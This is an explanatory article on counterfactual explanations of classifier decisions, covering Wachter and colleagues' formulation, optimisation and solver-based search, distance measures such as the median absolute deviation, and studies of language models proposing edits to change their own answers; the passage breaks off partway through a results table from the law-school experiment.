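# How counterfactual explanations of classifier decisions work, and why they describe the prediction and not its real-world causes

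## What a counterfactual explanation says about a decision

A counterfactual explanation describes how a person's data would have had to differ for an automated classifier to make a different decision about them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) introduced the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, using the example of a loan. A lender rejects an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and tells them the loan would have been approved if their income had been £45,000.

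Counterfactual explanations take the general form "The model returned score p because a set of variables V had the values v₁, v₂ and so on. If V had had the values v₁′, v₂′ and so on, and every other variable had stayed the same, the model would have returned score p′." In the loan case V contains only income, but it can contain several variables. Ideally the new values differ from the old ones as little as possible.

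Researchers now use such explanations widely. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) traces the later work back to the 2017 method. That work includes versions that produce several different explanations for one decision and versions that respect causal relations between variables. The basic form has stayed the same, and it does not include whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.

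### Scores, thresholds and the decision boundary

A classifier is a function that takes the recorded facts about a case, called its features, and returns a guess about something unknown. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan write X for the features, Y for the unknown target and Ŷ = f(X) for the guess (read "Y-hat") in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. The target may be a future event, such as whether an applicant will pay back a loan, or a past fact that nobody has yet established, such as whether a company's transactions were fraudulent.

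Classifiers commonly compute a single number, the score, and compare it with a threshold. A natural score is the probability of a positive outcome given the features, P(Y = 1 | X = x). If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a threshold of 1/2 is best because it gives the fewest errors. A lender who loses more on a default than on turning away a good customer will demand a higher probability of repayment.

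The chapter's example is body mass index, a simple score of this kind. The features are height H in metres and weight W in kilograms, the score is W/H², and a classifier might flag anyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes. With height on one axis and weight on the other, every possible person is a point on a plane, which is the input space. The points that score exactly 30 form the curve W = 30H², which is the decision boundary. A model with forty features has a forty-dimensional input space and a boundary that nobody can draw, but the principle is the same.

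Someone who is 1.76 m tall and weighs 95 kg has a score of 30.7, just over the threshold of 30. At 92 kg the score would have been 29.7, so "had you weighed 92 kg, the classifier would not have flagged you" is a correct counterfactual explanation. "Had you been 1.78 m tall" is also correct, since 95 kg at that height gives a score slightly under 30. One decision usually has many such explanations, because many different changes to the inputs would move the score across the threshold.

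The factual input, x, is the data that the classifier received. The counterfactual input, x′, is the altered data, and the target score, y′, is the score that the altered data must reach. For example, the paper *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) describes an applicant whose score f(x) is below a threshold τ, and defines the explanation as a minimally changed profile whose score is at least τ. Finding that profile is an optimisation problem. The general form from 2017 uses scores, while the loan example uses a decision. The threshold connects them, because a new score changes the decision when it falls on the other side of the threshold.

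### The prediction and the outcome it estimates

Suppose a nurse misread the height scale, and the person in the example is really 1.78 m tall. When someone corrects the record, the score drops below 30 and the flag disappears. The person's chance of developing diabetes stays the same, because nothing about the person has changed. The correction changes the prediction Ŷ but not the true outcome Y, as one should expect, since the explanation mentioned only the classifier.

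A causal graph is a diagram in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first directly helps produce the second. The arrows never form a loop, so one can trace any variable back through its causes.

In *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) use such graphs to separate the prediction from the true outcome. The prediction is always an effect of the features, since the model computes it from them. The true outcome may be an effect of the features, may be one of their causes, or may share a cause with them. For instance, when a classifier predicts diabetes from a blood-sugar reading, the reading causes the prediction, even though the disease causes the high reading in the patient.

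The difference remains even when a classifier is highly accurate. *Classification* gives the example of a classifier that predicts for every person that they will not have a fatal traffic accident in the coming year. It is nearly always right because such accidents are rare. But no change to a person's data would change its output, so its predictions have no counterfactual explanations, even though many things would change a driver's real risk.

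### Where the form comes from

Wachter and colleagues took the form of their counterfactual explanations from the theory of knowledge. On the traditional account, a person S knows a proposition p if p is true, S believes it, and S has good reason to. This account has trouble with beliefs that are true by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* discusses an old case in which a traveller mistakes a mirage for water, and there happens to be water at that very spot. The traveller's belief is true, but few would call it knowledge. In 1981, Robert Nozick proposed a further condition, which philosophers call sensitivity: if p were false, S would not believe that p. The traveller fails this condition because the mirage would have produced the same belief without the water.

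Wachter and colleagues replaced one letter to get "If q were false, S would not believe p." S is now the classifier, p is its output and q is some fact in the input. The claim is that q explains why S believes p.

Replacing p with q removes truth from the condition. Nozick's version ties a belief to the fact it is about. Applied to a lender's model, it would read: if this applicant were not going to default, the model would not have predicted a default. That is a claim about how Ŷ depends on Y. The altered version is about how Ŷ depends on X, and it can hold even for a baseless belief. In the paper's example, someone believes a person is trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn, and would not believe it if the person had been born in June. The star sign fully explains the belief but has nothing to do with honesty. According to the paper, such statements describe only S's beliefs, "which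 need not reflect reality", and can be made without knowing of any causal link between q and p.

Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a condition on knowledge, which says that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Their main objection is that the condition allows George to know that he has hands, since he would not believe he had them if he didn't, but implies that he cannot know he is not the handless victim of a deceiving demon, since such a victim would also believe he was not one. Whatever the force of this objection against Nozick, it does not affect counterfactual explanations, because they do not claim that the classifier knows anything.

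The phrase "closest possible world" comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1973 gave an account of what sentences with "if … had been" mean. A possible world is a complete way things might have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives a simpler version of the account, in which "if A were the case, C would be" is true when C holds in all the closest worlds where A holds. Lewis measured closeness by similarity to the actual world. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" can therefore be true even though the match would not light in a room without oxygen, because worlds with no oxygen in the room are further from ours than worlds in which someone simply strikes the match.

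For a classifier, the possible worlds are points in the input space, x is the actual world, and a distance function replaces similarity. Lewis starts with the supposition A, finds the nearest worlds where A holds and checks whether C holds there. Wachter and colleagues instead start with the score they want, p′, find the nearest point that has it and identify how that point differs from x.

Closeness depends on context even in ordinary speech. In W. V. Quine's example, if Caesar had been in charge in the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb if the conversation is about his brutality, or catapults if it is about his choice of weapons. Wachter and colleagues likewise prescribe no single measure of closeness for all cases, but their definition does hold all the other variables fixed. A counterfactual input that raises income from £30,000 to £45,000 therefore changes nothing else, even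 though such a rise often comes with a change of career.

### What the recipient can do with it

A counterfactual explanation contains little information, but it is enough for much of what a person facing a decision might want. Wachter and colleagues, writing in the context of European data protection law, set three aims for an explanation. It should help the person understand why the decision was made, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what would have to change for a better result in future under the current model.

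The explanation in the loan example serves all of these purposes. An applicant who learns that they were refused because their income was £30,000 can check the figure. If it is wrong, they can contest the refusal without knowing how the model came to use income. If it is right, they have some idea whether a pay rise would make it worth applying again. A single explanation can be unhelpful, for example when the feature it identifies is recorded correctly and is beyond the person's control, so the authors recommend offering several.

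To understand or contest a past decision, an applicant needs only an explanation that is true of the model the lender used. Advice on how to get a different decision in future also depends on the lender still using that model. Ferrario and Loi (2020), in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, point out that organisations retrain their models as new data arrive. The retrained model may refuse an applicant again even after they reach the £45,000.

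### Other ways of explaining a model

Much of the machine-learning research on explanation before 2017 focused on simplified approximations of the model itself. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a well-known method of this type, fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one near a single case. The user has to trade off how accurate the approximation is, how easy it is to understand and how large a region it covers.

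Wachter and colleagues illustrate the problem with local approximations using a curve that has one input. They fit straight lines to it at the same point, over ranges of different widths, and some slope up while others slope down. Then they ask which input would bring the score to −10 or below. One line gives −2.5, where the real score is 91.5. Another gives roughly 0.9, a local peak of the curve, and two more imply that no input would work. The counterfactual answer, which they find on the curve itself, is 2.15. They drew this curve to make their point, so it shows that local approximations can fail in this way, but not how often they do. They also grant that the two approaches are hard to compare, because someone who wants to know the slope at their own position learns nothing about it from a counterfactual.

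Counterfactual explanations still have the modest advantage of always being true of the model, because the method uses the model's actual predictions, as *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) adds that methods that rank features by importance explain a score, whereas a counterfactual explains a decision, a distinction practitioners often overlook. For example, income may account for most of an applicant's score and still make no difference to the refusal, if the score is so far below the threshold that no realistic income would raise it enough.

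Explanations of roughly this kind predate current machine learning methods. In one example from the literature on rule-based expert systems, a program recommends a tax cut and lists high inflation and a trade deficit as the reasons. Wachter and colleagues rewrite this as two counterfactuals: the program would not have recommended the cut if inflation had been lower, or if there had been no trade deficit.

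The work they consider most closely related to their own is Martens and Provost's *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, which studies classifiers that keep advertisements off objectionable web pages. The features are words, and there can be millions of them. The paper defines an explanation as a set E of words in a document D such that deleting all of them changes the class, but deleting only some of them does not. If C is the classifier, then C(D \ E) ≠ C(D), and C(D \ E′) = C(D) for every smaller set E′ inside E. For one page, the set was *welcome, fiction, erotic, enter, bdsm, adult*, and deleting all six words stopped the classifier from labelling the page as adult.

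The method can only delete, so it can't raise an income or add a word. It also doesn't guarantee the "closest" counterfactual, because even when no word in the set is superfluous, a different, shorter set may exist on the same page.

Martens and Provost distinguished explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works, and held that the first supports the second when the model reflects reality. They found "welcome" an odd sign of adult content until they recalled that such sites often open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age. The model had learned a real pattern in adult sites. But an owner who deleted the six words would get the page past the filter without removing any pictures.

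## Setting up the search for the smallest change

Finding a counterfactual input is a lot like training the classifier in the first place. A model such as a neural network contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns an input into a score. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the known answers in past cases. If w stands for the weights, xᵢ for the data in case i and yᵢ for the known answer, training looks for the weights that minimise, across all the cases,

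ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ) + ρ(w)

The loss ℓ measures how far a score is from the known answer. The term ρ penalizes the weights, usually to keep the model from becoming needlessly complicated.

To explain a decision, Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the input instead. The target score y′ replaces the known answer, and the distance from the factual input, d(x, x′), replaces the penalty ρ. The new problem is usually much smaller. One network they trained to predict law students' first-year grades has 941 weights by their count but only three inputs, so the search has three numbers to find.

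### The objective

The counterfactual input is the x′ that solves

minimise over x′ the maximum over λ of: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The expression is the squared gap between the score and the target, weighted by a nonnegative number λ (lambda), plus the distance from the factual input.

It may seem odd to maximise anything here, since both the gap and the distance should be small. But consider what happens to a single candidate x′ as λ grows. If the candidate misses the target, even slightly, the squared gap is positive and λ times the gap grows without limit. If the candidate hits the target exactly, the gap is zero and only the distance remains, whatever λ is. The maximum over λ is therefore d(x, x′) for inputs that reach the target and infinity for all the others. Choosing the x′ with the lowest maximum is the same as solving

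minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

This second version is easier to understand, but the version with λ is easier to compute because the search can start from an input that misses the target and gradually improve it.

Sometimes no input reaches the target. For example, many classifiers produce probabilities that can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never equal it, so a target of exactly 1 cannot be reached. The maximum over λ is then infinite for every candidate, and the exact problem has no solution. For any fixed λ, the calculation still returns the input with the best compromise between gap and distance, but someone has to check whether that compromise is good enough.

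### The procedure

In practice, one starts with a modest λ and finds the x′ that minimises the total. If the score of x′ is too far from the target, one keeps raising λ and solving again until the score is close enough.

Each of these steps normally uses a gradient, which lists how fast the total would change if each input rose slightly. An optimiser moves every input a little in the direction that lowers the total, recalculates the gradient and repeats. Wachter and colleagues used ADAM, a standard optimiser that adapts the size of its steps, but they found that any optimiser able to train the classifier seemed to work equally well.

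Computer-vision researchers were already doing nearly the same calculation for a different purpose. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes a classifier put it in a different class, and a well-known method called DeepFool looks for the smallest such change. Wachter and colleagues describe adversarial perturbations as counterfactuals by another name. Although a rejected applicant needs a change they can understand and an attacker wants one that nobody will notice, fast techniques developed for attacks on very large networks also work for explanations.

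### A loan applicant, worked by hand

Suppose an applicant has an income of 30 and savings of 2, both in thousands of pounds, and the lender's model is

score = 0.02 × income + 0.05 × savings − 0.2

The applicant's score is 0.5, and the lender requires 0.8. We measure distance as squared Euclidean distance, which is the square of the change in income plus the square of the change in savings.

Let g be the gap that remains between the new score and 0.8. At the minimum, a tiny further change in either input would add as much to the distance as it took off the penalty. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

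change in income = 0.02λg, change in savings = 0.05λg

Together these changes raise the score by (0.02² + 0.05²)λg, or 0.0029λg. The gap was 0.3 to begin with, so g = 0.3 − 0.0029λg, which rearranges to

g = 0.3 / (1 + 0.0029λ)

| λ | Income | Savings | Score | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.00 | 2.00 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 100 | 30.47 | 3.16 | 0.567 | 0.233 |
| 1,000 | 31.54 | 5.85 | 0.723 | 0.077 |
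| 10,000 | 32.00 | 7.00 | 0.790 | 0.010 |
| limit | 32.07 | 7.17 | 0.800 | 0 |

The explanation is that the applicant would have scored 0.8 with an income of about £32,070 and savings of about £7,170. Savings change by two and a half times as much as income because an extra £1,000 of savings raises the score two and a half times as much as an extra £1,000 of income.

Raising income alone to £45,000 or savings alone to £8,000 would also have worked, since either change gives a score of 0.8. The squared distances are 225 for the change in income, 36 for the change in savings and 31.03 for the mixture, so the mixture is the smallest of the three. With a different distance measure, another change might be the smallest.

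Each row of the table gives the nearest input that produces the score in that row. For example, the row for λ = 1,000 gives the smallest change that would have produced 0.723. A search that ends early has therefore found the smallest change that reaches a score short of the target.

Solving once with a very large λ can be difficult because the total becomes very steep in the direction that changes the score and stays shallow in the others. The curvature differs between the two directions by a factor of 30 at λ = 10,000 and by a factor of 291 at λ = 100,000. Steps of a sensible size for the shallow direction then overshoot in the steep one. If the model is also curved, a large λ can make the optimiser stop at the first input it reaches with the right score, however far that is from the original. Raising λ in stages avoids much of this, since each solution is a good starting point for the next.

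### How the search goes wrong

The most common fault is that the search stops just short of the threshold. If the lender in the example accepts any result within 0.01 of the target, the search ends at λ = 10,000 with a score of 0.79, and the explanation describes an applicant whom the lender would still refuse. Rounding the exact solution to an income of £32,070 and savings of £7,170 also leaves the score too low, at 0.7999. When Wachter and colleagues looked for changes that would give three women a diabetes risk score of 0.5, their program printed a score of 0.51 for each. A difference this small hardly matters for a risk score, but it could matter for a yes-or-no decision. The remedy is to aim slightly past the threshold and test the final, rounded input with the lender's actual decision rule.

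A search can also aim too far. Alibi's *Counterfactual Instances* documents a widely available Python implementation that loosely follows the 2017 method. It multiplies the distance by λ, instead of the gap, so it starts with a high λ and lowers it. The program tries values from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻¹⁰ to find where counterfactuals exist, then repeatedly halves the range to find the largest λ that keeps the score within a set tolerance of the target. By default the target is a probability of 1 and the tolerance is 0.05, so the result must score at least 0.95. For a classifier that decides at 0.5, reaching that score takes a change well beyond the smallest one that would alter the decision, unless the user lowers the target.

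Many implementations keep λ fixed. Kinjo (2026), in *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations*, gives three reasons for this: the constrained problem is often hard to solve, an exact target may have no solution, and a fixed λ can naturally be read as how much shortfall one will tolerate. But in the loan example, with a linear model and squared distance, a fixed λ closes the same fraction of the gap for every applicant. At λ = 10,000 that fraction is 29/30, so nobody quite reaches the target.

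Suppose now that the search may change only the applicant's savings, and only up to £5,000, so the highest possible score is 0.65. Increasing λ raises savings to that limit and then has no further effect. If the gap between the score and the target stops shrinking as λ increases, there is a problem with the search, such as a limit that puts the target out of reach.

A local minimum produces the same sign. This is a point from which every small step makes the total worse, although a better point exists further away. Suppose a model's score rises to 0.7 at savings of £5,000, dips, and then climbs to 0.8 at £10,000. A search that begins at £2,000 will get stuck near £5,000, and its output will look like that of a search for an unreachable target. Worse, a local minimum can reach the target and still be further from the original input than necessary, and only another search that finds a closer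 point will reveal this.

Wachter and colleagues therefore run the search from several random starting values of x′ and keep the best result. Any other minimum that reaches the target can serve as one of the alternative explanations they recommend offering. More restarts make it more likely that the best result is the nearest counterfactual, but don't guarantee it.

Restarts also don't reliably find alternative explanations. In the loan example, the total has only one minimum, so every run ends at an income of 32.07 and savings of 7.17. Restarts would never find the two single-feature explanations, an income of £45,000 or savings of £8,000, though an applicant might find either more useful. Finding either one requires holding the other feature fixed. Alibi starts only from the original input and keeps every qualifying input it finds along the way, so its results are likely to be variations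 on a single explanation.

Some models have no useful gradient. A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no tests and gives the same score to everyone who ends up at the same leaf. If a tree gives 0.85 to applicants with savings above £5,000 and 0.5 to everyone else, a small change in savings does not change the score of an applicant who has £2,000. The gradient is zero, so the optimiser does not move and returns the applicant's own data as the "counterfactual". Alibi can estimate gradients for a model whose workings are hidden by changing each input slightly and comparing the outputs, but the estimate here is also zero because a small change from £2,000 does not reach £5,000.

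### Searching with a solver

*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2020) turns the search into a series of logic problems and uses no gradients. The method first rewrites the model as a formula that is true of an input and an output exactly when the model gives that output for that input. For the small tree above, the formula would be "savings are above 5 and the score is 0.85, or savings are 5 or less and the score is 0.5". Neural networks need longer formulas, but the principle is the same. In a common design, each unit of the network computes a weighted sum and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on zero if it is not. This becomes "the sum is at least zero and the output equals the sum, or the sum is negative and the output is zero".

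A second formula requires x′ to lie within some distance δ of x. The method combines the two formulas and passes them to a satisfiability solver, a program that either finds values that make the combined formula true or proves that there are none. The solver can therefore determine whether any counterfactual exists within δ of x.

The method finds the nearest counterfactual by repeatedly halving the range of possible distances. The loan applicant's nearest counterfactual is 5.57 units away (the square root of 31.03). Suppose we know only that the distance is between 0 and 16. We check and find a counterfactual within 8, none within 4, one within 6, none within 5, none within 5.5 and one within 5.75. After these six checks, we know the distance is between 5.5 and 5.75. Karimi and colleagues scale their distances to run from 0 to 1, so ten checks are enough to find the distance to within a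 thousandth, and seventeen to within a hundred-thousandth.

The method guarantees that its result is within the chosen tolerance of the nearest counterfactual, and it supplies a distance below which no counterfactual exists. It works for decision trees, forests and neural networks. It can also prove that no counterfactual exists even at the largest possible distance, which distinguishes an unreachable target from a search that got stuck. However, the guarantee applies only to the chosen distance function, so if that function measures the size of changes poorly, the result can be provably nearest without being the smallest change in practice.

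The method was tested on three public datasets, two standing in for loan decisions and one for bail decisions. For each model, the solver found a counterfactual for all 500 people tested, each of whom had received an unfavourable prediction. These counterfactuals were on average closer than those from other methods by 70.2% and 75.4% on the loan datasets and by 21.1% on the bail dataset. The other methods were a search for the nearest real person with a favourable prediction, a method for tree ensembles and a method for linear models. None was a gradient search with restarts, so the experiment did not measure how far from the nearest counterfactual such a search usually ends up.

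The solver can take much longer than the rival methods, which needed at most 30 seconds. It was often nearly as quick for linear models, but for a neural network with two hidden layers of only ten units each, its average time ranged from about a minute to more than twelve hours, depending on the dataset, the distance and the tolerance. The networks in use today are far larger. The experiments used a general-purpose solver, and specialised ones were expected to do better.

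A solver can also produce alternatives if it is given an extra formula that excludes the answers already found. In the paper's example, a bank's model predicts that a borrower named John will default next month. His latest bill was $370, his latest payment was $40 and he has some university education. One counterfactual has him paying $1,448 with a bill of $368. Another has a payment of $1,241 and no bill, and a third has a payment of $390, no bill and a graduate degree. These are usefully different, but the formula requires only that each new answer differ from every earlier one in at least one feature, even if only by a dollar. The $2 change in the bill in the first counterfactual shows that a result very close to the optimum can still include a trivial change.

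Karimi and colleagues raise a related worry, that a very precise search may show that a few dollars more in an account would have reversed a decision, which the applicant may find hard to believe. They point out that the fault then lies with the classifier, which really does treat two almost identical people differently, and that the bank's engineers would want to know about it.

### Asking a language model for the edit

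When the classifier is a language model, researchers can use much less computation by asking the model how the text would have to change to change its answer. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) ran an early version of this test in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* They gave models a paragraph and told them to reverse its sentiment with as few edits as possible. Researchers call the result a self-generated counterfactual explanation. To check it, they give the edited text to the same model in a new conversation. The edit is valid if the answer changes, and minimal if no smaller edit would have changed it.

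Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tried this with seven open models on six datasets. Validity, the share of edits that produced the intended answer, ranged from 42% to 99% across models on one-sentence film reviews. On school mathematics problems, where the model had to revise the problem so that its answer became a given number, validity ranged from 0% to 13%. In one case, a model had correctly answered that a parcel weighed 16 pounds, and the researchers asked it to change the problem so that the answer would be 25. It changed a starting weight of 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When it solved the revised problem, it answered 26.

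The successful edits were often large. On the film reviews, the average edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and replacements) was between 42% and 80% of the length of the text. Using a new conversation was also essential. When the researchers left the original question and the request for an edit in the conversation, one model's validity on the mathematics problems rose from 0% to 86%, probably because they showed which answer the edit was meant to produce.

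Edit distance measures how much a model changed an input, but not the smallest change that would have changed the prediction. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) measured both in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They built three small datasets that contain every possible combination of a few features. The income dataset, for example, combines 80 ages with 24 levels of education to make 1,920 imaginary people. They had each of seven language models predict whether each person earned more than $50,000. Because they had a model's prediction for every possible input, they could look up the true nearest counterfactual and compare it with the one the model proposed.

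When asked for a counterfactual without further instructions, the models nearly always gave a valid one, but they changed more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 was valid every time on all three datasets, yet on house prices its edits exceeded the smallest valid change by an average of 42% of the greatest distance possible in the dataset. In 46% of the cases where it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it set every feature to its maximum. Across all models and datasets, only 2.9% of the answers were the nearest counterfactual.

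The team then asked for the smallest possible edit and explained how they would measure it. This time the models mostly undershot, proposing edits too small to change the prediction. On the income dataset, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. The edits that did work were very close to minimal, and the share that were exactly minimal rose to 14.9%, but no model got above 32% on any dataset. Undershooting does more harm than overshooting because it makes the explanation false. For example, a doctor might be told that a slightly lower blood pressure would have changed the model's assessment when it would not have. An edit that is larger than necessary still changes the prediction, so an explanation based on it is at least true of the model.

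Further checks narrowed down the cause of the failures. Rewording the request or changing the distance measure made little difference. Unstable predictions did not explain the failures, since 91.4% of one model's failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the original question. Poor arithmetic did not explain them either, at least for the reasoning models, which picked the closest of four options at least 98% of the time. The team also read 30 of one model's reasoning transcripts. The model compared candidates carefully by distance, but it wrote about the decision boundary as if it belonged to some other system and never tried to work out what its own answer would be. Instructing it to do so raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

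Results from 2026 look better at first sight. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama and Qwen models for minimal edits to film reviews and to short texts from which a given statement might or might not follow. On the film reviews, the smallest Llama model's edits changed its own answer 4% of the time, and the largest model's did so 89% of the time. For Qwen the figures were 12% and 87%. The rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

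These numbers don't conflict with the earlier ones, because the study measures how much of the original text survives and cannot find the true smallest edit. In the paper's sample prompt, a film that "was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. That reverses the verdict, but changing one or two words might have done the same. Reversing the sentiment of a review is also easier than locating a numerical threshold, since it is obvious which words to change and there is no penalty for going too far. The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025. Today's are much more capable, but it is hard to predict whether they are better at this, because Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance on their task.

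One way to get better edits is to bring back the search. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) let the model revise its edit repeatedly, using feedback that includes its confidence in each answer. This gave a better balance of validity and small edits than three existing methods. The process resembles the 2017 procedure of solving, checking the score and trying again.

Another way is to train models for the task. In *MACRO*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four models propose several edits for each text and scored every edit on whether it changed the answer and how much of the text it altered. They then trained the models to prefer the best edits to the worst. Across seven languages, the share of valid edits rose by an average of 12.55% relative to prompting alone, and the edited texts stayed slightly closer in meaning to the originals. The gain is modest. For example, the share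 of valid edits rose from 62% to 68% for one model on one dataset.

Mayne and colleagues suspected that the underlying problem is that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models on the verified results of experiments that edited a prompt and recorded whether the behaviour changed. The models became substantially better at predicting how an edit would affect their own answers, and the improvement carried over to a different kind of test, in which the prompt contains a planted hint. These results support the idea that training models to predict their own behaviour can help. Predicting what a given edit will do is easier than finding the smallest edit that works, but a model that did it reliably could at least check its own proposals before offering them.

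## Choosing the distance and keeping the result a possible input

The loan applicant's nearest counterfactual by squared distance combines a small rise in income with a larger rise in savings. Squared distance treats a £1,000 change in income as equal to a £1,000 change in savings, even if incomes in the population vary by tens of thousands of pounds and savings hardly vary. The problem is worse for features with different units, because working out how many years in a job equal £1,000 of income requires choosing a scale first.

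### Dividing by the median absolute deviation

As a sensible first choice, Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the absolute changes in all the features, after dividing each change by that feature's median absolute deviation, or MAD:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here xₖ is the factual value of feature k and x′ₖ is its counterfactual value. The MAD of a feature is the median distance of people's values from the feature's median, calculated over a reference population, usually the training data.

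Suppose five people earn 20, 25, 30, 40 and 60 thousand pounds. The median is 30, and the distances from it are 10, 5, 0, 10 and 30. The MAD is the median of those distances, which is 10, so a rise of £15,000 counts as 1.5 MADs. If the best-paid person earned £500,000 instead of £60,000, the MAD would still be 10. The standard deviation, the more usual measure of spread, would increase from 14 to 189, and the same £15,000 rise would go from about one standard deviation to less than a tenth of one. The MAD is much less sensitive to outliers. Dividing by it also cancels the units, so it makes no difference whether the lender records income in pounds or pence.

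The formula fails when more than half the population has the same value for a feature, because the MAD is then zero. This happens with almost every yes-or-no feature. DiCE, a popular method from *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019), uses the MAD for continuous features only.

Now suppose the MAD is 10 for income and 2 for savings. Raising the applicant's income from 30 to 45 gives a distance of 15/10 = 1.5, and raising savings from 2 to 8 gives 6/2 = 3. Making half of each change, £7,500 more income and £3,000 more savings, gives 2.25. Changing income alone gives the smallest distance, so the explanation is that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been £45,000.

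Only one feature changes because, with absolute differences, each further step in a feature adds the same amount to the distance. Raising the score by 0.1 adds 0.5 through income and 1 through savings, however far either has already moved, so switching from income to savings never helps. With squared differences, the first small step in any feature adds almost nothing and each further step adds more, so spreading the change across features always gives a smaller total. If we square the scaled changes in the same example, the closest solution is an income of £42,000 and savings of £3,200, with a total of 1.8 against 2.25 for income alone. In a model with forty features, nearly all forty would change a little, and the applicant would get a list that is very hard to use.

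Absolute differences make short explanations likely but don't guarantee them. For example, if the applicant's income could not go above £40,000, savings would have to rise to £4,000 as well. After the search, DiCE resets features with small changes to their original values. The threshold for "small" is the MAD or the tenth percentile of the differences from the median, whichever is lower, because the MAD can be large for a feature that varies a lot.

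Wachter and colleagues also give a statistical reason for using absolute differences. People can use a counterfactual explanation to check their records for mistakes. Suppose that errors in different features are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, in which the probability density of an error e is proportional to exp(−|e|/b), where b sets the typical size. Multiplying the densities adds the terms |e|/b in the exponent, so the most likely set of errors that could account for a refusal is the one with the smallest weighted sum of absolute differences. The MAD is a questionable choice for b, though, because it measures how much incomes differ between people, not how inaccurately a lender records them.

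### Whose spread counts

Suppose the lender calculates its MADs from a population with more varied savings, so that the MAD for savings is 5 instead of 2. Raising savings to £8,000 is now a distance of 6/5 = 1.2, which is less than the 1.5 for income. The explanation is now that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had £8,000 in savings, although neither the applicant nor the model has changed. The explanation switches from income to savings when the savings MAD rises above 4, the value at which both changes have a distance of 1.5.

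Both explanations are true of the model, and the distance only determines which one the applicant receives. But an applicant who treats the explanation as advice will act differently depending on whom the lender used for comparison.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) object to this in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. In their example, one lender's data make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the job, and a competitor's data make it $10,000. An applicant might qualify with either $8,000 more income or one more year in the job. For the first lender, the extra income counts as 1.6 years, so it would recommend waiting a year. For the competitor, it counts as 0.8 years, so the competitor would recommend earning more.

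Barocas and colleagues would rather measure a change by the money, effort or time it takes the person to make it. They admit that this is difficult, because the same change can be easy for one person and hard for another, and applicants may not be able to list everything that matters to them. Their view is compatible with the 2017 paper, where users of the method are expected to refine the distance for their subject and task. The MAD is a reasonable default for a lender that knows nothing about an applicant's circumstances, but it is calculated from other people's data, so it doesn't measure how hard a change would be for that applicant.

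### The law-school experiment

Wachter and colleagues compared three distances on a simplified dataset of law students that is common in fairness research. It contains each student's race (0 for white, 1 for black), grade-point average (GPA) before law school and score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. The grade-predicting network mentioned earlier has two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and its scores are on a scale where 0 is the average. (The reported count of 941 weights would fit three hidden layers, while two give 521.) Models trained on these data are known to be biased against black students, and the team expected the results to show that bias.

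For each of five students, they searched for the nearest input with a predicted score of 0. The cells below give GPA, exam score and race, in that order.

| Student | Predicted score | Actual data | Squares | Scaled squares | Absolute / MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 3.1, 39.0, 0 | 3.0, 39.0, 0.3 | 3.0, 37.0, 0.2 | 3.1, 35.0, 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 3.7, 48.0, 0 | 3.5, 47.9, 0.9 | 3.5, 39.5, 0.4 | 3.7, 33.5, 0.0 |
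| 3 | −0.77 | 3.3, 28.0, 1 | 3.5, 28.1, −0.3 | 3.5, 39.8, 0.4 | 3.3, 34.4, 0.1 |
| 4 | −0.83 | 2.4, 28.5, 1 | 2.6, 28.6, −0.4 | 2.7, 37.4, 0.2 | 2.4, 39.3, 0.2 |
| 5 | −0.57 | 2.7, 18.3, 0 | 2.9, 18.4, −1.0 | 2.8, 28.1, −0.4 | 2.7, 35.8, 0.1 |

With plain squared distance, the search barely changed the exam score and gave the students meaningless race values such as 0.9 and −1.0. Research on adversarial perturbations often caps values to a sensible range, but capping race between 0 and 1 would remove only the negative values and leave the fractions. The team therefore clamped race by running the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then keeping the closer result. The closer result always had a race of 0, so the explanations for the two black students include a change of race. The results for the other two features follow.

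| Student | Actual GPA, exam | Squares | Scaled squares | Absolute / MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1, 39.0 | 1.5, 38.4 | 3.0, 34.0 | 3.1, 34.0 |
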